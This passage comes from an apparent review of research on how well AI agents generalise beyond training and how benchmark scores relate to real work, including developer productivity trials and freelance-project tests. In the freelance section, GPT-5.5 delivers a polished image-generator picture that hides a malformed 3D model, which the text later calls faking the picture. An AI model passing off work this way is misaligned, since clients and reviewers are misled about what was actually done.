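| With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
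| Ordinary | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Agents trained with noise scored 4 to 5 points higher on noisy tests and 1 to 2 points higher on clean ones than agents given ordinary training. Ordinary training also improved noisy scores, but it improved clean scores more, so the gap between clean and noisy scores widened. Training with noise made the gap smaller than it was before training.

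Noise in training can help or hurt, depending on how it is added. On food-delivery tasks with noise, the 8B model scored 21.5% with the full method, 20.0% without the gradual increase in difficulty, and 16.0% with no noise in training. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 13.3%, hardly better than the 11.8% before training. This may not apply to simpler tasks, because Zhou and colleagues got good results with perturbed examples alone.

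Chen and colleagues describe a customer who wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never made the return. The agent trained with noise completed both returns. In 78% of 23 noisy retail tasks that only the trained agent solved, the untrained model similarly gathered the right information and then failed to act. The comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary training might also have fixed some of these failures.

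The study does not show whether the method helps with unfamiliar kinds of noise, because its noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench and the researchers held no category of noise out of training. The test tasks may also be familiar. The main text describes automatically generated training environments, but according to the appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks used for testing. The comparison with ordinary training would still be fair in this respect, because both agents trained on the same tasks. The small gains on clean tests suggest somewhat broader competence, but only within these kinds of customer service.

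### More environments

A developer can also add whole environments to an agent's training. Xi and colleagues trained on a mixture of five environments, which left none for testing. In newer studies, researchers generate hundreds or thousands of environments automatically and test agents on outside benchmarks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for three things: collecting more runs in one benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. Only the last exposes an agent to new tools or new consequences of its actions.

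In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments. For each topic, one agent collected data from the web and turned it into a database. Another agent wrote tools for reading and changing the database, along with tests for each tool. The researchers kept the tools that ran and passed more than half of their tests, then generated tasks that required several tool calls.

As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, an 8B model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments. About half of the total improvement came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

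These figures overstate the effect of variety in environments. The score at zero environments matches that of the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the rise appears to include the benefit of training itself, which began with supervised learning from 40,000 runs by a stronger model. A fairer test would keep the amount of training the same and change only the number of environments.

The finished 8B agent improved far more on some benchmarks than on others. Its score rose from 26.2% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, where agents also use tools to read and change a database. On Claw-Eval, a set of assistant tasks, it rose only from 25.6% to 30.5%. On one group of simpler function calls, it fell from 90.2% to 83.3%. The training carried over to new environments but helped most in those that resembled the generated ones.

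*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports continued gains at a larger scale. Training in 3,000 coding environments raised a model's score on NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories, from 23.8% to 36.5%, and training in 5,577 raised it to 46.4%. The gain per thousand environments fell only slightly, from 4.2 points over the first 3,000 to 3.8 points after that. But the training tasks also involved rebuilding repositories, so the result resembles that of CoinRun, where training on more levels made agents better at new levels of the same game.

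Gains from adding training environments can also be modest. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 environments raised the score on BFCL-v3, a test of function calling, from 35.0% to 37.5%. In *EnvFactory* (2026), scores on the same benchmark's multi-turn tasks rose as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase brought a smaller gain, but it also added fewer environments.

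### Which environments to add

How training environments fit together may matter more than how many there are. *CompoWorld* (2026) compared 1,000 training runs from separate environments with 1,000 from the same number of combined environments. Training on the combined environments led to higher scores, with 17.5% against 9.6% on a banking test and 33.3% against 12.8% on AutomationBench. Training on separate environments left the model slightly worse than before on two tests, including the banking one.

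Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, ran one of the clearer held-out tests. They collected 200 environments, such as mazes and board games, in which the agent has to interpret images, and set 30 aside at random. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on either all 170 remaining environments or a selection of 30 of them, with 7,680 training samples in each case. The table shows scores in the held-out environments. For tasks with several turns, the score is a scaled reward rather than a success rate.

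| Training | Single-turn tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with gradually harder tasks | 22.1 | 16.8 |

To choose environments by ability, the researchers had GPT-5 break down recorded runs into skills, such as identifying the target's position. They then added one environment at a time, favouring those that required new skills. They avoided environments that were similar to those already chosen, or that would push the model's weights in an opposing direction during training. In the last row, the agent also started with text descriptions and hints, which the researchers gradually removed as it improved.

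The agent trained on only about 45 samples per environment when it used all 170 environments, compared with 256 when it used 30, so the result does not show that 170 environments would still be worse with a larger budget. The comparison between the two sets of 30 is fairer, and in it the choice of environments determined whether performance on multi-turn tasks fell or rose.

Unlike most of the methods above, this one clearly raised scores above the original model's in environments where the agent had never trained. However, the selection used some information from the test, because the researchers drew up their list of skills from all 200 environments, including the 30 they held out. The agent still earned less than a fifth of the possible reward on multi-turn tasks.

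## Agents observed at work, and what benchmark scores predict

Researchers can also study agents in ordinary work, or give them jobs that professionals have already been paid to do. These studies come closest to showing what a user wants to know. But people often decide when to use an agent and for what, which makes it harder to tell what caused a result.

### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 experienced developers. They brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Permission to use AI was randomised for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

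Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The mistaken estimates still matter because many claims about AI and productivity rely on users' own reports.

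METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published estimates in February 2026, along with reasons to distrust them (METR, 2026). With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

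The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 84, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show no saving.

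METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but doesn't know by how much. This judgement relies partly on conversations with participants, and participants in the earlier study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The newer participants' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence, though people may also prefer AI because it makes the work more pleasant.

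### Freelance projects

METR's trials measured developers who used AI as a tool. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents working alone, by giving them the briefs and input files from 240 finished projects, most of them collected from freelancers. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

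Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when successes are rare, because two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

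When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 5 points. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

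Better models account for only part of the rise. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July the budget was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work before the first one submitted it.

Of the earlier agents' failures, 45.6% involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved missing or unfinished parts. Some newer failures are harder to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and malformed.

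### Professional tasks with automatic grading

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also starts from work that professionals had completed, but uses software for most of the grading. The agent works on a computer with the relevant programs installed and cannot see the expert's result. A script then scores the agent's output from 0 to 1.

On many tasks, the output scores zero unless it meets a required condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is. The pass rate counts only tasks with full credit. For outputs such as video, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and the script combines the answers.

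The table shows pass rates from June 2026. "Near-Term" tasks are those agents could already partly do, "Full-Spectrum" tasks cover all 55 professional fields in the benchmark, and "Last-Exam" tasks are the hardest.

| Model and harness | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
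| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

A graphical program is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead of using it. When Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, they found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of professional knowledge.

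Scores have risen quickly since then. In a copy of the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* saved in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

Comparing these figures directly with June's would exaggerate the progress, because version 1.1 has a different set of 122 tasks. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, uses 147 tasks and is closer to June's set of 152. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of those 147 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2%, so the change of tasks alone added 5 points to one model's score and 8 to the other's. The best score on roughly the original tasks still rose from 24.0% to 38.2% in less than six months. That is a large gain, but some of it could come from contamination, since all these tasks are public.

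### More code and slightly more software

If agents are useful at work, organisations that use them should produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

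The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, a factor of 1.5, while these colleagues go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The researchers would divide 1.5 by 1.2 and attribute a factor of 1.25 to AI.

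In the researchers' preferred analysis, AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by 46%. The rest of the rise affected all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the 46% estimate is also uncertain. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

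The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That share is a weak measure of quality, though, because a team may never notice a fault, or may fix it without undoing the original change.

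The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's 2025 result, which came from mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures AI's effect on finished software as well as on code. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares those who adopted AI with similar ones who did not. With autonomous agents, the cumulative increase in commits (saved sets of code changes) reached 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not increase.

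They explain the difference by human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A low elasticity means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that people still do, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%.

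### Limits of agents and limits of organisations

A company may release little extra software because its agents write poor code, or because they write good code faster than people can review it, test it and decide what to build next.

The company that He and colleagues studied had a clear shortage of reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. This suggests to He and colleagues that the delay came from a queue rather than from bad code.

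Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for most of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request.

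Agents fail most of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and *Agents' Last Exam*, even though neither has managers or review queues. Apart from any grading mistakes, these failures come from the agents and their harnesses. The agent was also mostly responsible for the losses in Project Vend, where customers talked it into discounts.

The two kinds of limit are hard to separate in practice, since agents' unreliable work is part of the reason a company needs so many reviewers. In METR's merge study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If nearly all such patches were good, a company could safely check fewer of them. An experiment could help separate the limits by giving some teams more reviewers without changing their agents. If those teams released much more software, the shortage of reviewers was the main limit. Neither better agents nor more reviewers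 would necessarily increase how much people use apps in total, since people have limited time for them.

### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for broad transfer is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including some with very different tasks. Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one such number. Epoch AI plots each model's result on the game Earthborne Rangers against the score that the index predicts, to show which models play better or worse than their general level implies.

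Sun and colleagues ran 14 models in the same harness for *Agents' Last Exam*. Models that scored higher on its Near-Term tasks also tended to score higher on its Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam tasks. The correlation between average Near-Term and Full-Spectrum scores is 0.93, so a straight line based on one accounts for about 86% of the variation in the other. The correlation between Near-Term and Last-Exam scores is 0.77, perhaps because nearly all the scores on the Last-Exam tasks, which are the hardest, are close to zero. However, these are all parts of one benchmark with the same designers, and a few tasks belong to more than one part.

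Separate benchmarks can agree as well. Four models have scores on both FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes, and version 1.1 of *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers many professions:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 40.2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 38.5% |

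The four rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the best and worst are 21 points apart on the first and only 5 on the second.

Models can rank differently on different tests. Claude Fable 5 automated more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5 but passed slightly fewer tasks in the June version of *Agents' Last Exam*. Its larger budget on the freelance projects may have contributed to its lead there. GLM 5.3 is second to last among the 15 entries on version 1.1 of the exam, but Snorkel AI lists it second on separate tests of finance and insurance underwriting. Those lists show only the top three models, and the strongest competitors may not have been tested.

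A common factor also doesn't show that learning one kind of task improves performance on another. A developer that trains its new model on coding, web browsing and office work together will see all three scores rise even if no skill carries over between the tasks. In the training experiments, which test this directly, gains were usually much smaller outside the training environment than inside it. A user whose work is unlike anything in the training may therefore get less from the model than the common factor suggests.

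### Why a correlation does not fix the success rate

As with the robot simulators, a high correlation across models does not show how often any of them will succeed in a new setting. A simple model with a common factor shows why:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the setting, and a measures how sharply success depends on the difference between C and D. The table uses a = 1 and invented values for the rest.

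| | Benchmark (D = 0) | Easy workplace (D = 0.5) | Hard workplace (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 2) | 88% | 82% | 12% |
| Model B (C = 1) | 73% | 62% | 5% |

Model A is better everywhere, and its benchmark score of 88% is compatible with success rates as different as 82% and 12%. More benchmark results would make the estimate of C more precise, but estimating D requires testing at least one model in the workplace, or two if a is also unknown.

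GPT-5.5 in Codex solves 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In June, the same model in the same harness passed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that an agent can attempt from the command line. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the exam's harder and longer tasks.

The same mistake can arise in grading. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to replace the human evaluators of freelance projects. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models was about 3%, as it was for human evaluators, and then used it on newer ones:

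| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed two to three times as many projects. A judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it to discover, for example, that GPT-5.5 faked its bathroom picture. The Center for AI Safety suggests that current agents are bad at judging such work for the same reason they are bad at doing it.

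### Tidy and messy tasks

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with a clear goal and everything the agent needs. In its 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR rated its tasks on 16 properties that make real work messier, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both. Even METR's messiest tasks were fairly tidy compared with much real work.

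The newer tests extend this comparison only partway. Freelance projects are messy in that they involve many kinds of file and depend on taste, but the researchers checked that every brief was complete and left out projects that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

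The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects and the autumn scores on *Agents' Last Exam* therefore extend METR's finding to more kinds of work, but not to work with missing information. The experiments with shortened requests and changing repositories are more informative about such work.

Outside software, the length of a task is also a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. In METR's tests, agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. An agent that can do four-hour programming tasks therefore may not manage a four-hour design job.

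### Work that software can check

Some of the clearest real successes of agents have been in tasks where a computer can check the result. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean examines every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Lean accepted some of the proofs. Hobbyists also used agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that had previously taken teams of volunteers years.

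These were real problems, often harder than anything in a coding benchmark. But as in training environments, and unlike in most workplaces, the agent could test an attempt, see whether it had failed and try again. *Agents' Last Exam* includes a similar task, in which the agent has to recreate a game using a particular program. A script gives the same commands to both versions and compares the maps, characters and events.

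A reliable check also makes a low success rate much less of a problem. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60. Software can discard the failures, so this chance, called pass@60, is the relevant measure. With bathroom designs, a person would have to inspect them one by one and might accept a bad one.

The checks differ in strength. Lean verifies that a proof is valid, but a person must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Comparing an original game with its copy covers only the situations that somebody tries, so the two may behave differently in others. Most software projects have an even weaker check, because they have no finished program to compare with and rely on tests that developers wrote for the cases they thought of.
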